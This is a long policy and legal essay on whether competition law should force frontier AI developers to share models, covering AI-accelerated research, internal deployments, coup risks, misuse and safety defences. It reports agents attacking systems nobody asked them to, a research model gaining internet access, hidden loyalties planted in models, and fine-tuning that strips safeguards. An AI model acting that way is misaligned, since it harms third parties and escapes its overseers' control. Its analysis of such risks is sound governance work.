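The economist Martin Cave was more hopeful about forced access in 2006. He described a "ladder of investment", on which a new telephone company first leases most of what it needs, wins customers, and then gradually builds its own network. The evidence for this is weak. Bacache, Bourreau and Gaudin (2014) studied 15 European countries from 2002 to 2010 and found no sign that leasing local lines led competitors to build their own new access networks.

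Cursor first bought access to other companies' models and later built its own, but it built on Moonshot AI's open weights, which were shared without a court order. If a duty to deal left closed developers' bans on distillation in place, a customer could build a large business on someone else's model but would get little help in replacing that model.

### AI that speeds up AI research

AI models now do part of the research that produces their successors. If the developer with the best model gets the most help from it, a small lead could grow into a large one. The most detailed outside study of this is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed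 about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing.

METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models have improved on a general index of ability 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the causes simply add up, the models would have improved about 1.2 times as fast as in the earlier period without AI's contribution.

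The estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be easier to speed up than ordinary research. Outsiders can't check the most informative evidence because Anthropic redacted most of it, telling METR that it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". If that information would help competitors, part of Anthropic's advantage lies in what its researchers know, and a duty to sell the model would not give competitors that knowledge.

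Anthropic says Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Campbell (2026) reported the figure in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* in September, when the company published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Anthropic's own models rated the work, and people supervised what Claude led.

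If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole job would take 74% as long, a speed-up of about 1.35 times (1 ÷ 0.74). METR's higher estimate can be right only if Claude also speeds up the work that people still lead, or if other causes matter more than METR thinks.

By contrast, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October by Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found no significant acceleration in the laboratory's AI research process as a whole. Parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal index of ability was rising at a steady rate.

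A month later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026)). Both statements could be true, because if each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI may be doing a lot of work just to keep progress steady. Companies also have reasons to stress AI's contribution in interviews and to play it down in safety reports, where a high figure might warrant extra precautions.

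If Anthropic is improving twice as fast as before and Google is not, Anthropic's lead should be growing. Released models don't clearly show this yet. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was only about three months behind the best closed ones by Raschka's measure, so knowledge and techniques still seem to spread quickly. But that comparison excludes unreleased models.

### Models that nobody sells

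The difference between released and internal models already affects the evidence on how fast AI is progressing. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise steady progress, while the internal models make the acceleration visible.

In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), the safety organisation Apollo Research warned that the most advanced AI systems will first be used inside the companies that develop them, and it found almost no rules for that stage. In one of its scenarios, a company uses AI to automate its own research and gains economic power out of public view. Outsiders usually follow progress through new products, but a company that used its best model mainly for research would have little need to release it. Apollo contrasted this lack of rules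 with industries such as pharmaceuticals and nuclear power, where regulators step in before anything goes on sale.

An access duty is poorly suited to models that a company keeps secret, because competitors can't request access to a model they don't know exists. Even outside reviewers can be slow to report. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that models from mid-July had posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. By then the models were almost four months old. Five days later, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, a conclusion it based on the models it expected to build.

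Disclosure rules would help more than a right to buy. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* proposes that developers publish information about their internal models' capabilities, how staff use the models, what safeguards apply and who is responsible for them. Regulators would then at least know how far a company's internal tools had moved ahead of its products, though nobody would gain access to the model.

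If a competitor did find out about the model and asked for access to it to speed up its own research, it would face the precedents of *Trinko* in America and *Bronner* in Europe. To prove that the model was indispensable, it would have to counter the evidence in Google's October report, which describes a frontier developer that kept up its rate of progress without much acceleration from AI.

A competitor that won access in court would also gain less than it seems. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, loosely estimates that AI companies run their own models with 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users do. That lets a company use thousands of copies of a model as a research staff that runs experiments around the clock, instead of using one copy as an assistant. To do the same, a competitor would need a huge allocation of computing power along with the model,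 and the developer would have to take that capacity away from its own research. It is hard to imagine a court ordering this to help a direct competitor.

### The coup argument

Some researchers worry more about political power than market power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought point out that a coup needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, so it can collapse when enough of them refuse. If AI could do their work, whoever controlled it would need far fewer people to cooperate.

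Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three dangers. A leader could have AI systems built to obey him personally. Someone at a developer could secretly build such a loyalty into a model that an army or ministry uses. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons. AI-accelerated research makes the last danger more serious, because a developer could go from slightly ahead to far ahead before others had time to respond.

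They propose rules against using AI to seize power, which developers would build into their models, and outside checks on how the most capable systems are used. They also want developers to share advanced capabilities with several independent parties, so that no single group has exclusive access. This is meant to give people who could resist an attempted coup tools about as good as those of the people attempting it.

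The strength of this argument depends mainly on how large a lead could become. A developer three months ahead probably could not overpower a state, and today's AI can't replace an army. The argument is stronger for a head of government, who already commands soldiers and would need AI mainly to replace those who refuse orders. It would also be much stronger if research accelerated several times over. METR's estimate makes that easier to believe than it was in 2025, but the estimate comes from one company over about a year.

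An essential-facility duty would do little to produce the kind of sharing that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want, because it benefits businesses that compete with the developer or buy from it. Courts, legislatures, election officials and independent parts of the armed forces are best placed to stop a coup, but they don't compete with Anthropic or OpenAI, so they would have no claim to access, and neither would the EU's cybersecurity agency.

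API access is also least reliable when it would matter most, because if the people running a developer tried to seize power, they could begin by switching off their opponents' accounts. A court could order them to restore the service, but even the unusually fast WhatsApp order took almost eight months. An opponent with its own copy of the weights and enough computing power could keep using the model. A copy of the weights would therefore protect opponents far better than an API account, but it is also the kind of access that courts are least likely to order.

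Forced access could increase the danger from hidden loyalties. Suppose a model secretly favours its developer's chief executive. The more companies, ministries and police forces build on that model, the further the bias spreads. A government would be safer using models from several developers, but forced access would make it easier for everyone to keep using the leading one.

Wider access offers some protection, but courts don't always have to force it. Anthropic set up Project Glasswing voluntarily, and its partners fix software flaws that hostile groups could otherwise exploit.

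Political concerns once played a larger part in competition law. Senator John Sherman defended his bill in 1890 by arguing that a country that rejected kings should not tolerate monopolists. Robert Pitofsky wrote in 1979 that excluding political values from antitrust law was "bad history, bad policy, and bad law". American courts now concentrate on harm to competition, which is also the focus of Article 102. A judge might mention the danger of concentrated political power, but a claimant could not win by proving it.

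### Who would choose the customers?

A duty to share can also strengthen the company it binds. In the Kingsbury Commitment of 1913, AT&T settled an antitrust dispute by agreeing to connect independent telephone companies to its long-distance lines and to limit its purchases of competitors. The independents' customers could now call across the country, so the independents had less reason to build their own long-distance network. AT&T could present itself as a responsible monopoly under public supervision, and it dominated American telephony for another seventy years. Other causes contributed, including a 1921 law that made it easier for AT&T to buy competitors, but the agreement left AT&T with its main source of power, the long-distance network.

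Forced access could help a dominant AI developer keep its position. Once a regulator had approved the developer's prices, security checks and service levels, competitors might have to meet the same standards, which large companies could do most easily. Officials who depended on the developer for technical information might come to feel responsible for its stability. Businesses guaranteed access to its models would also have less reason to support breaking it up.

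Letting the government decide who may have access creates a different risk. The June 2026 export-control order showed that officials can suddenly decide who may use a model. A licensing office could favour companies that support the government and delay those that criticize it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar count heads of government among the people most able to misuse AI, so giving the executive control over access would move power from a company to one of the groups they fear most.

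Tejas Narechania and Vanderbilt law professor Ganesh Sitaraman argue in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the AI industry is concentrated at several layers, and that this threatens democracy and national security as well as prices and innovation. Access is only one of the tools they recommend; others include structural separation and public models. They draw on the law of railways, banks and utilities, where lawmakers wrote general rules in advance instead of waiting for a court to find an abuse. A rule that everyone gets the same terms leaves less room for favouritism by a developer or an official.

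General rules still leave some discretion. A developer that is short of computing power has to put some customers first, and a model with dangerous abilities may need a security check that some applicants fail. Whoever sets the criteria for that check has considerable power over the market. An independent agency that publishes its reasons and has to defend them in court would be safer than a minister acting by private letter, though it would also be slower.

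The Open Markets Institute, an American anti-monopoly group, focuses more on the companies that supply the model developers. Its *AI in the Public Interest* (2023) argued that the largest technology companies could dominate AI because they already controlled cloud computing, data and the main routes to customers. It called for governments to stop these companies from discriminating between customers and to treat cloud computing as a public utility. This is a good objection to a duty that covers only models. An order against Anthropic would not reduce the power of Amazon and Google, its investors and suppliers. Fair access to the cloud would also help new developers train their own models, which would spread power more than adding another customer for Claude.

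Both proposals are better suited to limiting a developer's power over dependent businesses than the power it gains from faster research. A regulator enforces equal treatment by comparing what one customer gets with what other customers or the developer's own applications get. If a company uses a model only to build its next model, the regulator would have no customers or applications to compare.

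## Would forced access spread dangerous capabilities?

How far forced access would spread dangerous capabilities depends mostly on which kind of access a court orders. A developer can cut off an API account, but it cannot switch off a copy of the model's weights that someone else holds. A copy would therefore give more security than an API account to people who fear a powerful AI developer, but also to criminals.

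### From API accounts to weights

An order to sell ordinary API access would spread dangerous capabilities the least. Almost anyone can already open an account, and the firms that developers have turned away, such as Windsurf, were commercial rivals or belonged to one. The developer would keep its safeguards and could close misused accounts.

Closing an account does not undo harm already done. In September 2025 Anthropic caught a hacking group, which it believes works for the Chinese state, using Claude Code against about thirty organisations. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the company spent ten days tracing and banning the accounts, but that the group broke into a few of its targets. Monitoring is harder when people use a model through another firm's application, because the developer sees the request but not who typed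 it. An access order would be riskier if it stopped developers from requiring application firms to check their own users.

Access to fine-tuning is riskier. Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards for less than 20 cents. Even well-meant fine-tuning weakened the safeguards somewhat. The altered model normally stays on the developer's servers, so the developer can delete it.

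Forced access to an unreleased model could spread abilities that nobody outside the developer has yet. The developer could withdraw access later, but it might not know what to watch for if it had not finished testing the model. An attacker could do a lot of damage with a few weeks of access to a model that finds unknown software flaws.

Nobody can recall model weights once they have spread. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later someone posted them online. Every forced transfer would add another holder who might leak the weights. If each holder independently had a 5% chance of a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak among five holders would be about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵). Anyone who obtained the weights could also train away the safeguards.

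Publishing weights isn't always dangerous, though. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned one to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) reports that the fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, a closed model OpenAI was already selling, and added little to what other open-weight models could do. The danger comes from transferring a model well ahead of anything people can already download. But an essential-facility claim is strongest for that kind of model, because a model with close substitutes is not indispensable.

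### Structured access

In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for almost nine months, fearing that people would use it for disinformation, and then published the weights. In 2020 it offered GPT-3 only through an API. Toby Shevlane named this approach in *Structured Access* (2022). He thought researchers had focused too much on which information to publish, when a developer could instead let people use a model without handing it over. The developer has to limit what users can do with the model and stop them from modifying or copying it. Both are easier when the model runs in the cloud.

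By late 2026 the leading developers were drawing finer distinctions between users when granting access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one underlying model. Fable is on general sale with strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which started in February 2026, gives users who verify their identity more help with security work.

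Anthropic has one threshold for models that could help people make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, and a higher one for novel weapons. In September it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold, and in November it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one.

A developer that controls access to its model can cut off competitors as well as criminals. A duty to deal would have to stop it from cutting off competitors while still letting it cut off criminals. This is fairly easy when the company seeking access makes a coding assistant, but much harder when it is a security firm that wants the abilities the developer restricts.

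### How much danger have models added?

The best evidence on biology is a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026). Between June and August 2025, the participants attempted tasks typical of virus research. About half could use AI models, and the rest had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.76).

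Only about nine people succeeded in total, so the trial could have missed a modest effect. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, including growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the other group. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models were more than a year old by late 2026, and the trial did not test trained biologists.

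Results from written tests are more worrying. In *Virology Capabilities Test*, Götting and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAI's o3 correctly answered 43.8% of questions about practical laboratory problems, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. But the trial suggests that good answers did not enable many beginners to complete the laboratory work.

AI has already had a visible effect on cybersecurity, for defenders as well as attackers. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at turning software flaws into working attacks. It was less clear how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice.

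By mid-November 2026, public records for the year listed more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities, over twice the total for 2025. According to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI, and the share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. The number of exploited flaws therefore about doubled, from fewer than 700 to at least 1,400. The steady share is evidence against the fear that attackers would exploit a rapidly growing share of known flaws, but these figures don't show whether the attackers used AI.

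### Copying through the API

Distillation lets a customer copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to train their own models on Claude's outputs. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in a memo to a congressional committee the same month. Anthropic warned that models trained this way may lack the original's safeguards.

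It is hard to know how much the three developers gained, since they also do strong research of their own. Cursor became more independent by building Composer on Moonshot's Kimi, and if Anthropic is right, Claude may have partly made that possible.

Distillation makes API access harder to reverse, because a developer can close an account but can't remove what another model has learned. A duty to sell to known application firms would probably add little risk if developers could still forbid distillation and look for it. The accounts in Anthropic's report got access without a court order. A duty to sell to rival developers would be riskier, because those rivals could openly make large numbers of requests and claim an ordinary business purpose.

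### What restriction costs

Defenders need many of the same tools as attackers. Krebs on Security reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and that Microsoft credits language models for the volume. After the US government's export order in June, a group of security experts urged the Trump administration to ease the limits on Mythos, according to BanklessTimes' *Cybersecurity Leaders Urge Trump to Lift Anthropic Mythos AI Restrictions* (2026).

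The investor David Sacks, who had advised President Trump on AI, objects more generally. Fortune (2026) reports that he wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute". Sacks predicted that a regulatory agency for AI would create long queues for model approval and handicap America against China.

Developers' control over access also hinders outside safety researchers. Longpre and colleagues (2024) warned in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that researchers who test a model for dangerous behaviour risk losing their accounts for breaking the developer's terms. Some studies of how a model works internally require access to its weights. Like the EU's cybersecurity agency, most of these researchers would have no claim under an essential-facility duty.

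Restricting access also only delays the spread of dangerous capabilities. Barry estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, so on that estimate open-weight models would match it in late 2026, or around mid-2027 if they also had to make up Mythos Preview's lead over the trend.

The value of the delay depends on how quickly defenders use it. In November, *Infosecurity Magazine* reported on a critical VulnCheck review of Anthropic's public ledger of AI-found flaws. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so the ledger showed fixes for only about 4%. Admitting more security firms might speed up repairs. It would help attackers only if some of them also gained access, so vetting applicants makes more sense than excluding every competitor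 of the existing partners.

### Are more rivals less careful?

If forced access let a competitor catch up with the leading developer, that developer might also become less cautious. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, fears that commercial pressure will lead developers into a "race to the bottom", and cites *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 formal model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman.

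In the model, teams race to build the first transformative AI, and each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety wins. If the winner's safety level is s, the chance of disaster is 1 − s. A team values its own safe victory at 1 and another team's at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between them.

Suppose two teams both know that one is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can win by choosing just under s − Δ, for an expected value of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. Overtaking pays when

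s − Δ > (1 − e)s, or s > Δ ÷ e.

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most Δ ÷ e without being overtaken. If e is 0.5, a lead of 0.3 allows safety of 0.6 and leaves a 40% chance of disaster. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

The model assumes that one team wins everything, and it leaves out customers, regulators and lawsuits. It is most relevant to access that helps a competitor build frontier models, such as access to weights or an unreleased research model. Selling Claude to an independent coding assistant on fair terms does not normally narrow the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI.

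Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, has argued that competition reduces the risks of AI, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. This is plausible because customers and employees can leave a careless company only if they have somewhere else to go. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. He says those companies usually became more interested in the practice after a few candidates mentioned it. He calls this a "race to the top", but accepts that competition for revenue works against this and that a company in the lead speeds up the whole field.

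Competition on safety works best for practices that outsiders can see. Customers and recruits know little about how a developer tests a model used only for its own research, so competition gives the developer less reason to test that model carefully.

### The dispute over a joint slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Amodei proposed that the leading developers slow down together. His two main reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) were that AI was speeding up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within six to twelve months. Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators. Amodei also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments to then seek a global agreement.

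Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis responded favourably the same day. Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to start work.

American law usually forbids competitors to agree to produce less. Felstead lists a joint pause among the kinds of safety cooperation that might count as such an agreement. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because the Sherman Act does not let competitors decide that competition itself is harmful. Sharing test methods or accident reports is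 much easier to defend than agreeing to limit the pace of development.

AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption, but the Trump administration was hostile. Officials called the request "moat-digging" (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Federal Trade Commission Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Trump described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy".

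Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had earlier sought a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill. But the Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to exempt such powerful companies.

On 29 September Trump and six AI companies instead signed a voluntary accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen was more sympathetic to a slowdown than Washington was, and said the EU would bring AI developers together to discuss how public authorities could help them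 pace their work (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*).

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini had already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California on 18 September. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country and argue that an agreement to slow down makes subscriptions less valuable. They accept that each company may slow down on its own and that all of them may ask the government for regulation or an exemption.

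The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies agreed. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused the Baby Bells of agreeing to stay out of one another's regions, and the Supreme Court found that similar behaviour alone did not plausibly suggest an agreement. Public replies to Amodei's essay are stronger evidence, but a company can support a proposal without committing to it. Anthropic and OpenAI also released new flagship models in November, which makes it harder to argue that subscribers lost anything.

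Many competition specialists think the companies can cooperate on safety without an antitrust exemption. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for such cooperation than the debate suggests. Most of the experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, but several wanted official guidance, such as business review letters, in which the Department of Justice tells companies whether it expects to challenge a plan. One of them warned that industries have often used safety to justify anticompetitive standards.

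In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), Hanley and Rao go further and call the request for an exemption a ruse. Dave Karpf, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A leader's warnings can be true even though it has an obvious interest in keeping its lead.

A developer can also slow down alone without breaking competition law. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. A developer that pauses alone loses time while its competitors continue, which is why Amodei wants a joint pause. An exemption limited to testing and the pace of development would still leave the companies competing to supply application firms. If the exemption also let them decide together who may buy dangerous models, a firm they rejected might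 lose the right to sue under *Terminal Railroad*.

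## Can a developer lawfully refuse access on safety grounds?

A dominant developer can lawfully refuse access on safety grounds if the danger is real and the refusal goes no further than the danger requires. But a safety rule may also keep out competitors, and a court may struggle to tell which purpose it serves. American regulators faced this problem with AT&T for almost thirty years.

### AT&T and other companies' devices

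The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that snapped onto a telephone so that people nearby could not overhear the caller. More than 125,000 had gone into use since 1921. AT&T's terms of service forbade customers to attach any device "not furnished by the telephone company", and AT&T claimed the right to cut off anyone who did. The cup's maker complained to the FCC in 1948, and the FCC dismissed the complaint seven years later. It found that the cup could make the caller's voice noticeably quieter and less clear, and counted this as harm to the telephone system even though the cup did no physical damage to the network.

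A federal appeals court in Washington overturned the decision. Judge David Bazelon, in *Hush-a-phone Corporation and Harry C. Tuttle, Petitioners, v. United States of America* (1956), reasoned that only the two people on the line heard the muffled voice, and that a caller could get the same result by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece. Customers could use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". A similar distinction applies to AI. An application firm whose model gives poor answers mainly harms its own customers, who can leave, while a firm that lets criminals use the model to break into computers harms strangers.

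AT&T's revised terms still banned devices that linked its lines to other systems. One such device was the Carterfone, which let someone on a two-way radio talk to someone on the telephone. AT&T argued that it was responsible for the whole network and so needed control over every part. It also feared that outside manufacturers would resist improvements that made their equipment obsolete.

The FCC found no good evidence for either claim. In *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968), Commissioner Nicholas Johnson wrote for the FCC that AT&T could ban devices that actually caused harm and set reasonable standards for the rest, but could not ban harmless devices along with harmful ones. Even if AT&T did not know that the Carterfone was harmless, this was no excuse, because its ban applied to devices whether or not they were harmful. The ban also discriminated against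 other suppliers, because AT&T allowed its own connecting equipment.

AT&T then let customers attach other companies' equipment, but only through a connecting device that AT&T supplied. Critics told the FCC that this still assumed the equipment would cause harm. In 1973 state regulators studied 1,523 cases of trouble with customers' equipment and concluded that the equipment had worsened telephone service, according to the online History of Computer Communications. Because they studied only cases of trouble, they could not tell how often such equipment caused it, or whether AT&T's own equipment caused less.

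In 1975 the FCC decided that customers could connect equipment directly to the telephone network if it met published technical standards. Manufacturers had to register each model of telephone, and the telephone companies' own equipment had to meet the same standards. The Fourth Circuit upheld the programme in *North Carolina Utilities Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977). In 1983 another appeals court upheld an antitrust award of more than $270 million to the manufacturer Litton against AT&T, which had kept out Litton's telephone equipment by requiring a connecting device.

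The FCC's *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review of Adopting Technical Criteria and Approving Terminal Equipment* (2001) replaced about 130 pages of technical rules with a short definition of harm. The definition covers electrical danger to telephone workers, damage to network equipment, billing faults, and worse service for people who are not on the call. An industry body publishes the detailed standards, and telephone companies must connect any equipment that meets them.

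*Hush-A-Phone* and *Carterfone* are only partial precedents for AI. Both decisions applied a communications law that required telephone companies to offer reasonable terms, and no such law covers AI developers. An engineer can also test a telephone before anyone plugs it in, but the danger from a model depends largely on who uses it and what for. A standard for AI access would therefore have to cover customers as well as products.

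### Courts distrust private safety rules

European courts have been just as suspicious of dominant firms that take it upon themselves to enforce safety. Hilti made nail guns and the cartridges and nails they use, and held 70% to 80% of the market for nails that fit its guns. It refused to sell cartridges to customers unless they also bought its nails, and it asked distributors not to sell cartridges to Eurofix, a competing nail maker. Hilti said that its competitors' nails were dangerous or inferior and that it had a duty to protect users.

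The EU's Court of First Instance, now the General Court, rejected a safety defence in *Hilti* (1991). According to the judgment, Hilti had never asked the British authorities to ban its competitors' nails, and it had no independent studies from the time showing that they were unsafe. The Commission also pointed out that Hilti had told its sales staff not to criticise those nails in writing. The court held that it was "clearly not the task" of a dominant firm to eliminate products it considered dangerous when public authorities had the power to do so.

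Three years later the same court applied this principle in *Tetra Pak II*. Tetra Pak had about 90% of the European market for machines that package long-life drinks in sterile cartons, and it required customers to use only its own cartons. It argued that a faulty carton could endanger public health. The court answered that Tetra Pak could have protected the public by telling customers what specifications a carton had to meet (judgment on BAILII).

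Both companies were mainly trying to keep other firms' products away from their customers. Anthropic's refusal to make Mythos Preview generally available was different, because Anthropic was restricting its own product. *Hilti* would be more relevant if a developer cut off a coding assistant because it thought the assistant's safeguards were too weak. The developer would then be judging a competitor's product, as Hilti did.

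The leading American case, *Professional Engineers* (1978), is less useful against a single developer, because the engineers had acted together and the law is more lenient towards a developer acting alone. The Supreme Court rejected the engineers' safety defence of their ban on competitive bidding, writing that exceptions for dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute". Given that reasoning, a dominant developer still could not expect a court to accept that competition between coding assistants was itself unsafe, though it could argue that a particular customer was likely to misuse its model.

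### Who has to prove the danger?

In an American essential-facility case, the plaintiff has to prove that providing access is feasible, which is one element of the *MCI* test, and a real risk of misuse could defeat the claim on that element. In other monopolization cases, the plaintiff normally has to show harm to competition before the defendant has to give a legitimate reason for its conduct. The plaintiff can then try to show that the reason is a pretext or that the harm outweighs the benefit.

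A developer could defend a refusal by citing its legal liability, its reputation or the cost of monitoring risky customers. Harm to third parties is harder to use as a defense in an American antitrust case, because courts focus on competition. But such harm often hurts the developer's business too, since one whose model helped criminals attack hospitals would probably lose customers.

In Europe, the dominant firm has to prove its justification. The European Commission's 2026 Guidelines require convincing evidence and reject vague or purely commercial claims. If the evidence about a model's danger is evenly balanced, the developer would therefore lose in Europe but win in the United States against a plaintiff relying on *MCI*. Such evidence is often inconclusive, as the trial of AI models in biology showed, so who bears the burden of proof could decide a case.

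Objective necessity is the first of two kinds of justification the Guidelines allow. It lets a firm protect the security of its own services, as the Court of Justice accepted in *Android Auto*. A firm may also pursue a public interest such as product or network safety, provided the aim is genuine and objectively defined. The Commission lists legislation, non-binding official guidance and impartial technical standards as sources of such aims. A developer that could cite only its own safety policy would be in a weaker position. The restriction must also be proportionate, so it is not justified if a less restrictive measure would have achieved the same aim.

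The second justification, efficiency, fits safety less well. The firm must show that its conduct produces benefits that make up for the harm to consumers, that the conduct is necessary for those benefits, and that effective competition survives. The Commission counts benefits outside the market only to the extent that they reach the consumers whom the refusal harms, and most people who gain when a developer keeps a hacking tool from criminals are not customers of the company it excluded. A developer also could not easily argue that excluding competitors pays for its safety research, because the Commission generally considers the link between higher profits and research too indirect.

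### Real reasons and pretexts

A safety reason is more believable if the company gave it before the dispute began. The Commission cites a case against the drug company AstraZeneca, in which the court counted the company's lack of supporting internal documents against it. American courts look for similar evidence. Kodak stopped selling parts to independent repair firms and later claimed that it was protecting its patents. In 1997 the Ninth Circuit upheld a verdict against Kodak, partly because its own parts manager had testified that he had not thought about patents.

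When Anthropic cut off Windsurf, it cited limited capacity and OpenAI's planned purchase of the company, so it could not convincingly add safety as a reason later. But with Mythos Preview, Anthropic explained the danger when it announced the model, before any known dispute with an excluded security company.

OpenAI's decision to stop supplying Cursor was more mixed. OpenAI mentioned safe integration, but it proposed to keep supplying existing models for eleven weeks, so it cannot have thought Cursor's use of those models was an immediate danger. It may have had real concerns about later models.

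A court should also check whether a safety rule applies to the developer's own products. The FCC required this of AT&T, whose telephones had to meet the same standards as everyone else's. Claude Code kept using the Sonnet models that Windsurf lost access to. Anthropic's security scanner, however, ran on models that anyone could buy, so the restriction on Mythos limited Anthropic's product as well as its competitors'.

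If Anthropic put Mythos into its own scanner but refused to sell the model to competing scanner makers, it could argue that it supervised its own product more closely. That might be true, since it would control the entire service. But AT&T also claimed that only its own control could keep the network safe. A court would want evidence that an outside company could not provide comparable supervision.

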